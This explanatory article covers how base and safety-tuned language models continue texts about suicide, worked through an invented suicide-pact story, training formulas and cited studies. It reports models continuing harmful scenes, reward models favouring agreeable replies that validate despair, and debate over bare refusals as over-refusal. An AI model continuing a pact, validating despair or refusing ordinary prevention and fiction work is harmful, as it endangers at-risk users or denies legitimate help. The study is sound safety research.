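# How language models continue texts about suicide and self-harm, and how well safety tuning prevents it

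## What a language model does, and what counts as a safe reply

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* that many people now turn to chatbots when they are struggling, including in suicidal crisis. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that roughly 1.2 million users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* to argue for testing such systems.

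A model trained only to predict text tends to continue a document in the direction it is already going, even when the document is a story in which two people plan to die together. Developers therefore train their models further to give replies that contain nothing harmful and point the user towards help. To judge how well this works, readers need to know roughly how a model produces text and what clinicians would want the reply to contain.

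A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a local helpline elsewhere through the online directory Find A Helpline.

### Tokens, prediction and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The basic step in this loop is called next-token prediction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, describes the loop. The text that the model adds is called its continuation.

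Take the words "She filled the kettle to make some". Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.80, "coffee" 0.15 and "soup" 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over many thousands of other tokens.)

Such probabilities come from training on a very large body of existing text. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and a formula, the loss, scores the prediction against the token that actually came next:

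loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.22 if the training text continues with "tea", 1.90 if it continues with "coffee", and 3.00 if it continues with "soup". The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training changes the model's internal numbers in small steps to lower the average loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is the same as making the training text as likely as possible under the model.

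The training loss measures only how closely the model's prediction matches a text, not whether the text is true or good for the person reading it. Developers can choose which texts go into the training, but the loss is calculated in the same way for a crisis-line leaflet and a bleak short story.

When the trained model writes, software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature can make the probabilities more or less even before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "tea" rises from 0.80 to about 0.96, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.59.

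Because of sampling, the same message can get different replies, so a safety test can miss a rare but dangerous one. If a model gives a dangerous reply one time in a thousand, a tester who tries the message ten times has about a 99% chance of missing it. A product that receives the message a million times will give the dangerous reply about a thousand times.

### From base model to product

A model with only this training is a base model, and it has no settled role as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may add four more questions, as in an exam paper. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of openly documented models, describes the usual next stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, with the same next-token loss as before. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of replies and shift probability towards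 the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between replies. The result is a tuned assistant, which still predicts tokens but with different probabilities. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches the model to avoid harmful output and respond well to people at risk.

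A company then builds a product around the assistant. It adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. It may also run classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that flag risky text and can trigger a banner, a block or a change of model. Under its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic trains its model Claude to respond with empathy and refer people to human support, and it runs automated detection that brings up a banner with crisis services for the user's region. The protocol describes this detection as a feature of Anthropic's consumer application, so a researcher who reaches the same model through a developer interface may be testing the training without the banner.

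### The clinical terms

The Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, define suicidal ideation as the process of thinking about, considering or planning suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) distinguishes passive ideation, a wish to be dead without active intent, from active ideation, which involves intent or a plan. The paper is a primer for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academic, civil society and media organisations. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate injury to one's own body without intent to die. It often occurs in the same people as suicidal behaviour and is a strong risk factor for later suicide attempts, but clinicians respond to it differently.

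A suicide pact is an agreement between two or more people to die at the same time and, nearly always, in the same place. *Types of suicide pacts* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and puts pacts at about 1% of suicides. Although pacts are rare, they are a demanding test for a chatbot, because a pact needs a second person to agree and the chatbot could take that role.

Saltz and Leibowicz observe that these terms mark points on a range, and that people move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. Most AI systems have no information about a person's past attempts or past self-injury, which they also note are the most reliable indicators of future risk.

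### What clinicians want from a reply

In *5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide* (2024), the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) advises ordinary people to ask the person directly whether they are thinking about suicide, listen without judgment, help keep dangerous items out of reach, connect the person with a crisis line or someone they trust, and stay in touch afterwards. According to NIMH, studies show that asking about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

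Bentley and colleagues, all at the mental-health company Spring Health, turned clinical guidance of this sort into VERA-MH, a scoring guide for chatbots. It covers whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed, directs the person to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and stays within the limits of an AI system. Serious failures include supplying information about methods, discouraging the person from seeking human support, and validating despair in a way that could deepen it.

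Six clinicians used the guide to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three gave the same rating in about three quarters of the individual judgments. So clinicians can largely agree on what a safe reply looks like when they share a guide. But all six worked for Spring Health and had trained on the guide beforehand, so agreement among clinicians in general may be lower.

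These documents support a fairly stable standard. A good crisis response asks directly, shows care, supplies no means of self-harm, points to human help and does not abandon the person. A bare refusal, which only declines the request, meets one part of that standard. Adding a phone number helps, but Saltz and Leibowicz observe that ending the conversation and displaying a crisis number does not necessarily provide adequate support by clinical standards. Telling someone to call 988 is also not a safety plan, which in clinical practice is something a patient and clinician write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

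The standard for a safe reply comes from guidance for people helping other people. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists applying this guidance to AI among the field's unresolved challenges.

### Where experts disagree

Even clinicians using structured tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale predict suicide poorly, which raises the question of whether a chatbot should try to estimate how much danger someone is in. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Someone who keeps their thoughts to themselves can be wrongly labeled "low-risk", and someone no longer in acute distress can be labeled "high-risk" and harmed by the mental health system as a result.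 For these reasons, some in the field doubt that risk labels are appropriate at all.

People disagree more sharply about what should happen once someone has disclosed suicidal thoughts. The Partnership on AI discussed this with companies, clinicians and people with lived experience at a workshop in March 2026. Its account, *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, lists as an open question whether chatbots should proactively continue such conversations. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that they should in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. In their view, the "hard stop", a refusal with a templated hotline referral, protects developers from liability to the user's detriment, and a teenager who opens up for the first time may find it invalidating. They want a chatbot to act like a community helper, such as a teacher or religious leader who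 has learned to recognise warning signs, engage with the person and connect them to support. It would ask about risk, keep talking during the referral, and perhaps help the person rehearse a call to a crisis line.

Kaveladze and colleagues argue for longer engagement but have no trial showing that it leads to better outcomes. Several of them worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbots. They accept that people may come to rely too heavily on a chatbot, and they limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents. Saltz and Leibowicz report that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged trouble keeping their safeguards effective over long conversations. Staying with the person therefore means relying on the model when its training is less dependable. Much of the disagreement depends on how a model behaves late in a conversation, such as in its fiftieth reply, and researchers can measure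 that.

Escalation to other people can discourage disclosure, because some people say nothing for fear of the police or involuntary hospitalisation. Clinicians' duty of care can require them to break confidentiality, and crisis lines sometimes send emergency services without the caller's consent, a practice known as active rescue. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected the user directly to a human helper.

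In the survey *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The top-ranked reply acknowledges the person and then shows standard crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Support for escalation was also weakest among those at highest risk, with a score of +0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk, compared with +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year. These preferences don't show what would keep people alive, but a handoff won't help a person who declines it.

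How someone is referred to care also matters. In a "warm handoff", a provider personally connects someone with the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can do the equivalent.

Experts mostly agree on the aim of validation but differ over how far it should go. A skilled clinician acknowledges the patient's pain and also gently questions beliefs such as "everyone would be better off without me". Reward models tend to score agreeable replies higher because people prefer them, which pushes chatbots towards acknowledging the pain and away from questioning the belief.

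### Novel, research, leaflet or disclosure

Text about suicide or self-harm often comes from someone who is not at risk. A novelist may be drafting a scene, a student may need suicide statistics, a charity may want help with a prevention leaflet, and a parent may have found a worrying message on a child's phone. Replying to all of them with only a hotline number is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, including some that serve prevention. But people sometimes write about their own wish to die as a story, and someone who really is writing a novel can also be in danger.

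The words alone often do not show whether a sentence comes from a character in a book or from the person typing. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise one theory that traces the desire for suicide to two feelings, being a burden on others and not belonging anywhere. Either the character or the person could express these feelings, and a model that sees only the text has little to tell them apart.

VERA-MH handles the uncertainty by rating a false alarm as "suboptimal" and a missed sign of risk as having high potential for harm. Anthropic's detection is similarly cautious, covering fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm as well as requests for advice about helping someone else. A banner barely inconveniences a novelist and may reach a person who needs it, so the company can show it without deciding which of the two is writing. The company relies on the model's training for the harder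 decision of what the model should write next.

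## A suicide-pact story continued by a base model

Suppose a researcher gives a base model, trained only to predict the next token, the first page of a short story with no instruction or question. Two friends, both in despair, have been talking for most of a night, and they agree to die together. The page ends soon after, partway through the scene, and the model continues the story for a few hundred words.

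If the researcher repeats this, the continuations differ. In many of them, the friends keep to the pact. In others, one of them hesitates or somebody knocks at the door. Now and then, the story gives way to a newspaper report of two deaths, or to replies on a support forum from members worried about the person who posted. This example and its numbers below are invented, but they illustrate a real mechanism.

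### The opening as evidence

Someone who picks up a novel knows from the cover that it is a novel. A base model gets only the words, and the same words could open several kinds of document that tend to go on differently. A good prediction has to weigh up all of them:

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, d) × P(d | text), summed over every kind of document d

P(d | text) is the probability that the text so far belongs to a document of kind d. P(next | text, d) is the chance of a particular continuation if it does. The formula works for a single token or, as here, for a whole passage. With invented numbers for the story above, it looks like this:

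| Kind of document | Probability, given the page | Chance that the next passage carries the pact forward | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel or short story | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| News report | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Support forum | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.485 |

So the pact goes forward in slightly under half of the continuations, and nearly all of that comes from the novel.

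The formula is the law of total probability, a basic rule that holds for any consistent set of predictions, so it doesn't show that the network contains a list of document types. But training favours predictions that behave as if it had one, because a model that treats fiction and news reports alike will predict both less accurately, which raises its loss.

Another sentence on the page, describing the light in the room as one of the friends sees it, might be ten times as likely in a novel as in a news report or a forum post. Adding it would raise the novel's weight from 0.6 to 6 and leave the others at 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to one, the three probabilities would be about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the chance that the pact goes forward would rise from 0.485 to about 0.67. The added sentence has nothing to do with death and raises this chance only by making the page look more like fiction,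 where a pact is more likely to continue.

The same arithmetic explains why this model can be helpful when it continues a different text. Suppose the text opens with the name of a crisis charity, its opening hours and a line addressed to anyone who is struggling. The probability that it is a helpline page might now be 0.97, with 0.02 for a news report and 0.01 for a novel. If the chance that the next passage encourages the reader to get in touch is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 in the three cases, the total is about 0.88. The model's weights are the same as before. It may still give a telephone number that isn't real, because a plausible number is also a good prediction.

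### How the model's own words fix the direction

Once the model has written a passage, its next prediction depends on that passage just as it does on the researcher's page. A base model seems to barely distinguish between the two. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, spread its probabilities while processing answers written by itself and by four other models. The base version was about equally uncertain whichever model had written the answer. The version with later training was clearly more certain when processing its own answers.

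A single early draw can therefore make two runs from the same page end up far apart. In the invented example, each new passage has the same chances as before of carrying the pact forward: 0.7 in a novel, 0.2 in a news report and 0.05 on a forum. If the first passage carries it forward, that is further evidence for a novel, and the chance for the second passage rises from 0.485 to 0.63. After two such passages, the chance for the third is 0.68. If the first passage instead turns away from the pact, the chance for the second falls to 0.35, and if the second also turns away, the chance for the third is 0.24.

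Averaged over all possible runs, the chance for the second passage is still 0.485. When the model continues from its own text, each run becomes more consistent with how it happened to begin, but the output doesn't get darker overall, at least in this idealised version.

When Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base model continue web text at a temperature of 1, its uncertainty stayed roughly constant as the text grew. At lower temperatures its uncertainty fell, because the sampling kept choosing predictable tokens, which made the following ones even more predictable. A low temperature probably keeps a continuation going in whichever direction was likelier at the start.

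Rare continuations appear when enough are sampled. In the table, the chance that the page is a forum post and that the next passage carries the pact forward, with a forum member agreeing to join, is 0.005, or one run in two hundred. A researcher who samples 25 continuations will probably miss this one, and a researcher who samples a thousand will almost certainly see it. This continuation would also matter most if a real person had written the opening, because the model would then be writing the reply of the other person in the pact.

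This process doesn't require the model to want anything. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and one is drawn. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that pretraining (the next-token training that produces a base model) never exposes the model to the consequences of its own outputs, so it has no incentive to predict them, let alone to steer towards a particular ending.

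### Models as simulators of characters

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described this behaviour in general terms in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. In Janus's account, a base model simulates whatever process produced the text, such as a novelist and the people in the novel. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, a blog post about the essay, contrasts this with three older ideas of what an advanced AI might be: an agent pursuing a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to Janus's work, the model generally lacks the information to identify the one true process behind a text, which the numbers in the table above also illustrate.

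*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the idea with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot can play the first part, but it need not have settled on an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. On this view, characters work the same way. At the point where the researcher's text stops, many versions of the friend are still possible and the story's ending is not settled.

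Shanahan and colleagues separate the simulator from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, while the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". If one friend in the story urges the other on, the urging belongs to the character, and it would be a mistake to read it as the model's hidden opinion. Shanahan and colleagues accept, however, that the distinction "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play affects the world, including through the person using the system. The distinction offers little protection to a reader in despair, who reads the same words whatever produced them.

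The account has weaknesses. Shanahan and colleagues find the term "role-play" misleading because it suggests an actor who studied the part beforehand, and they prefer a comparison with improvised theatre. A more serious problem is that some character could have said whatever a model writes, so pointing to one after the fact proves very little. The account is more useful when it predicts something in advance, as it does in the game, where a player who had really chosen an object could not change it on request.

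The simulator account also fits base models better than the products built from them. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models given later training were three to four times less uncertain when continuing their own text than when reading other text. Given a vague request, such as to think of a food, those models had usually narrowed down the topic before the first word, while the base model's choices were much more varied. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the characters were never equally likely to begin with, and argues that later training gives the assistant a special place among them. The simulator account is still a good description of a base model continuing a page of fiction, but calling a tuned assistant "just" a simulator leaves out part of what its training did.

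### Early tests, 2020

If the opening is evidence about what comes next, harmful openings should lead to harmful continuations more often than harmless ones do. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested this for toxic language in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each to prompt five language models without safety tuning, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the text for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

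GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The other models had similar results. This measure is demanding and makes a moderate risk look large. If every prompt of a given type carried the same risk, the rates per try would be about 8% for toxic prompts and 3% for non-toxic ones. Real prompts vary, so these conversions are rough, but they show how much repeated sampling raises the percentages. Even without a prompt, the most toxic of 100 samples from each of the five models would, on average, be scored as toxic by the tool.

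CTRL, one of the five models, accepts a label for the kind of document to write, which is close to setting d by hand. With no other text, the Wikipedia label made CTRL's output much less toxic. The label hardly helped when it was followed by half of a toxic sentence, a dozen or so words. CTRL wrote something toxic for 82% of these prompts with the Wikipedia label and for 85% with a label for general web text. Some harmless-looking prompts also led all the models to write highly toxic text. These prompts tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. An opening quotation mark signals that someone is about to speak, so a model has to predict a speaker.

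A year later, *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on a larger model, used the same prompts and found that the continuation's toxicity closely followed the prompt's. The report links this to the frequent observation that large models are sometimes influenced too strongly by their prompts. The table describes an ideal predictor, but a real model may follow its opening further than the evidence justifies.

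These experiments measured rudeness. A quiet, tender scene in which two people agree to die would probably score as harmless on that scale, so the figures support the mechanism but don't show how often it produces dangerous text about suicide.

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked GPT-3 the same questions about the conspiracy theory QAnon but changed what kind of document the prompt appeared to be. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3's answers were mostly neutral. For instance, it answered that there was no evidence that the anonymous figure behind the theory was a military intelligence official. When the prompt began with three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view, GPT-3 answered that the figure was such an official, and the rest of its answers were consistently conspiratorial too.

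After three short examples in the prompt, and with no further training, the model's output read like a believer's page instead of a reference page. McGuffie and Newhouse give sample outputs from the first or second attempt at each prompt but don't count how often the change occurs, so the samples show only that it can happen. Still, a conversation that has been hopeless for several exchanges gives a base model the same sort of evidence about what kind of text it is continuing.

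### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The closest measurement to the pact story comes from *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft researchers took 10,376 passages from web pages on five kinds of harm, including "self-inflicted harm", which covers suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. They cut each passage where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, then had six base models from Google, Meta and Mistral each write up to 200 more tokens. The software always took the most likely next token, so each model gave one continuation per opening. The researchers then used a prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to sort the results into safe, harmful, or "topical", meaning text that deals with the subject without promoting harm.

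Across all subjects, 26.7% of the results were harmful. For self-inflicted harm, the figure was 72% when the opening was harmful and about 15% when it was not, a pattern the mixture formula predicts.

The 72% partly measures the harmful openings themselves, because the label applied to each opening and its continuation together. The labelling was also least precise on this subject. When Mendu and colleagues checked it against the judgment of two human experts, only 59% of the test pages it marked as harmful in this category were harmful, and the test set contained just twelve harmful pages of this kind. The 15% is higher than ordinary pages would give, because they chose the cutting points to bring out harm. In the other direction, taking only the most likely token misses the rare continuations that sampling would reach.

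Mendu and colleagues also labelled three million pages from datasets that developers use for pretraining, which gives some idea of what such models learn from.

| Collection | Harmful pages on self-inflicted harm | Topical pages on the same subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

FineWeb is filtered, yet it had a larger share of harmful pages on this subject than Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web. Mendu and colleagues describe the filters for C4 and FineWeb as lists of hateful and sexual keywords, and a page that romanticises suicide or extreme dieting may contain none of those. The labels have weak precision here too, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

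Results so far suggest that removing harmful pages from the pretraining data is not a simple remedy. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests from existing safety tests as unfinished text for a base model to complete. An ordinary base model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave a harmful completion in 44% of cases. A model of the same size, pretrained on different data, did so in 11% of cases. For this second model, the researchers had rewritten harmful web pages to explain the danger, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which someone declines a request, and added material on why such things cause harm.

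*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same completion test but varied when models began training on the rewritten material. Some began at the start of pretraining, others after 20% or 60% of it, and one group trained only on safe pages. With ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe pages were the least safe. The safest models started with safe pages and got the rewritten material partway through.

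Maini and colleagues had seen a similar effect in models with later training, and they suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material fails to learn how to respond to it. In terms of the formula, filtering lowers the probability of some kinds of document, but the model still has to continue a dark opening when given one. Rewritten pages give it examples of dark openings that continue with care. For the pact story, this would mean that a model benefits from having seen stories in which someone talks a friend out of suicide, and may gain little from having seen no stories about suicide pacts.

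*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tried another addition to the training text: regular passages of reflection on safety. On the same completion test, its ordinary base model gave harmful completions in 9.89% of cases, and two versions trained with the reflections did so in 2.92% and 1.01%. The two ordinary base models differed widely, at 44% and about 10%, so a rate for one base model tells us little about another. These tests mix many kinds of harm and give no separate figure for suicide.

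### Base models that have read chatbots

A good deal of text written by chatbots now ends up online, and newer base models learn from it. Their training data therefore also includes chatbot transcripts, in which the chatbot often refuses requests for something dangerous.

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, each formatted as a user's message to an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, while the chat versions of the same models refused 90%. Chatbot transcripts in the training data can't fully explain the base models' refusals, because LLaMA 1, one of the three, was trained on data from before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the instructions. Its refusals were shorter and blunter. People have always turned down requests in writing, and a base model can learn to refuse from that text. Commenters on the post also pointed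 out that the developers of Qwen2, a later version of one of the other models, deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, so a model described as a "base model" may have learned from more than ordinary web text.

The discussion also reports a test of Pythia, an older open model, which refused 13% of the harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant layout. Adding a two-sentence introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant was enough to make the model continue every request with a refusal, although many of these refusals were just statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to comply.

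This doesn't necessarily mean that a recent base model will break into an assistant's voice whatever text it gets. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection. It occurs more than 2,000 times per billion tokens in the example conversations that developers used to turn the OLMo 2 model into an assistant.

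Šekrst then had OLMo 2's base model continue texts that raised questions about an AI's inner life. It mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations but rarely wrote as one. Of the cases where it did, 74% came from prompts that opened a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a bare question, the model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations. The test covered a different subject from the suicide-pact story and used a small version of OLMo 2, with about a billion parameters. A larger and newer model might take on the assistant's role more readily.

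The layout of a test therefore matters a great deal. The researcher's page contains only two friends and a narrator, with no user or assistant, so a recent base model is unlikely to interrupt the scene with a hotline number. If the researcher types the same page after the word "User" and leaves a space for an "Assistant" to answer, a refusal or an expression of concern becomes a plausible continuation. A tester who sees only the second result could easily conclude that the base model is safe with such material.

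What people write about AI can also affect the assistant that a model imitates. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut their score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what people intend) from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank after assistant training but did not disappear.

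## The same story given to a tuned assistant

If the researcher pastes the same page into a chatbot, again without any instruction, the tuned assistant will probably answer with concern, a question or an offer to help with the scene. It still predicts one token at a time, but it will rarely continue the story of the pact. This is partly because the software has put the story inside a conversation, and partly because later training has changed which replies are likely in that setting.

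### From a page to a message

Chat software uses a short program called a chat template to turn the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers around the system prompt and each message to show who is speaking. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there until it produces a marker that closes the turn.

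The model is now continuing a transcript in which one person has sent a page of fiction and another is about to reply. "Outside, it had begun to rain" could plausibly come next in the story, but it would be an odd reply to a stranger who had just sent the page.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, makes the same distinction. Language models can continue any text, but OpenAI has fine-tuned its own on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. The application sets the role labels, and the model can't change them. Quoted text carries no authority, so a character's plea in a story is not an instruction to the assistant. The document also notes that the assistant can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The page could therefore come from a person in despair or from a test script.

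*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) put identical text under different role labels and found that the label affected whether models pointed out errors in it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that models' safety changed when parts of the chat format were missing, by an amount that varied between models.

If the user writes as one friend in the story, the assistant's turn comes where the other friend would speak. The format's markers show that the assistant is speaking, but not whether it should answer as itself or in character, so training has to determine that.

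### Learning from example replies

Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations keeps the loss from pretraining but changes which tokens count:

loss = −Σ log p(reply token | system prompt, user's message, earlier reply tokens)

Developers usually include only the assistant's words in the sum, so the model receives the user's story as input but isn't trained to write it. In longer conversations, some developers count every assistant reply and others count only the last.

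Suppose one training conversation contains a page like the researcher's, followed by a reply that takes the scene seriously, asks whether the writer is safe and gives a helpline. Each training step makes that reply a little more likely after that kind of message. The loss has no term for the harmful continuation, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to one.

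InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 tuning examples, while the openly documented Tülu 3 used about a million. The examples cover topics from cooking to programming, so probably very few resemble a suicide-pact story, and the model has to generalise from the rest.

Supervised fine-tuning can generalize poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets using directions such as "north" and were then tested with "left" and "right". Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. Street navigation is very different from suicide prevention, but a similar failure might occur there. A model that has learned to respond to "I want to die" might not recognize the same feeling when a fictional character expresses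 it.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training adds information about what to avoid, because each comparison also contains a worse reply. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, that accounts for the raters' choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, a gap of 2 means A wins about 88% of the time, and a gap of 8 means it wins about 99.97%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the report on InstructGPT, describes how OpenAI built its reward model by removing the final layer of the fine-tuned model and training the rest to output a single number.

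Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Taken too far, this finds flaws in the reward model. Replies can become long and confident without becoming more useful, or repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

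Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p_tuned / p_start) over the replies that the tuned model writes. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows when the tuned model gives high probability to replies that were unlikely under the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

The probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form:

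p_tuned(reply | message) = p_start(reply | message) × exp(r / β) / Z

Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Adding a little probability to a reply changes the objective at a rate of r − β × (log(p_tuned / p_start) + 1). At the best solution, this rate must be the same for all replies, because otherwise moving probability from a reply with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Then log(p_tuned / p_start) equals r / β plus a constant, which gives the formula.

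*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a reading that is more useful for this example, in which the starting model is a prior belief about what to write and the reward is evidence that updates it. The base model used the opening page in much the same way, as evidence about which kind of document it was continuing.

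The starting model in the formula is normally the one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's drift from that model.

### The story in numbers

To apply the formula to the pact story, suppose that only two replies are possible, a harmful continuation and a crisis response. After supervised fine-tuning, the harmful continuation is still twice as likely, so the odds are 2 to 1. The reward model scores the crisis response 8 points higher, and β is 1. (All of these numbers are invented.)

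new odds of harm = 2 × exp(−8 / 1) = 2 / 2,981 ≈ 0.00067

That is a probability of about 0.07%, or about 670 cases in a million, down from 67%. The continuation is now rare but still possible, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Any reply that the starting model could write therefore keeps some probability.

Changing one number at a time shows what this result depends on:

| Starting odds of harm | Reward gap | β | Harmful replies per million |
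| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 1 | 670 |
| 1 to 50 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 2 | 35,000 |
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 213,000 |

The last row is the most troubling because the model would still write the harmful continuation in about a fifth of cases, even though a gap of 2 means that raters would choose the crisis response 88% of the time. A gap that small is plausible for fiction, because a bleak ending can be good writing and some raters will reward it. The same plot written as a plain request for encouragement would probably get a much larger gap.

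### How closely practice follows the formula

Real training only approximates this result. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the formula as a target that training moves the model towards, and developers stop well before the model reaches it. The formula also applies to each message separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every message and trains on a limited sample of them. If that sample contained nothing like the pact story, the reward model never scored a reply to it, so training never applied the preference that the gap of 8 describes.

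The penalty matters less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. Many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have dropped the penalty. Without it, the ideal solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, but training ends long before that, so there is no simple figure for how much probability remains on other replies.

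Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train directly on pairs of better and worse replies. It rearranges the formula so that the reward becomes β × log(p_tuned / p_start), plus a term that is the same for both replies and cancels when they are compared. The method builds in the penalty through the starting model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. In the example above, the target would be the same odds of about 1 to 1,490. The original paper left open how well such a model handles messages unlike those in its training pairs.

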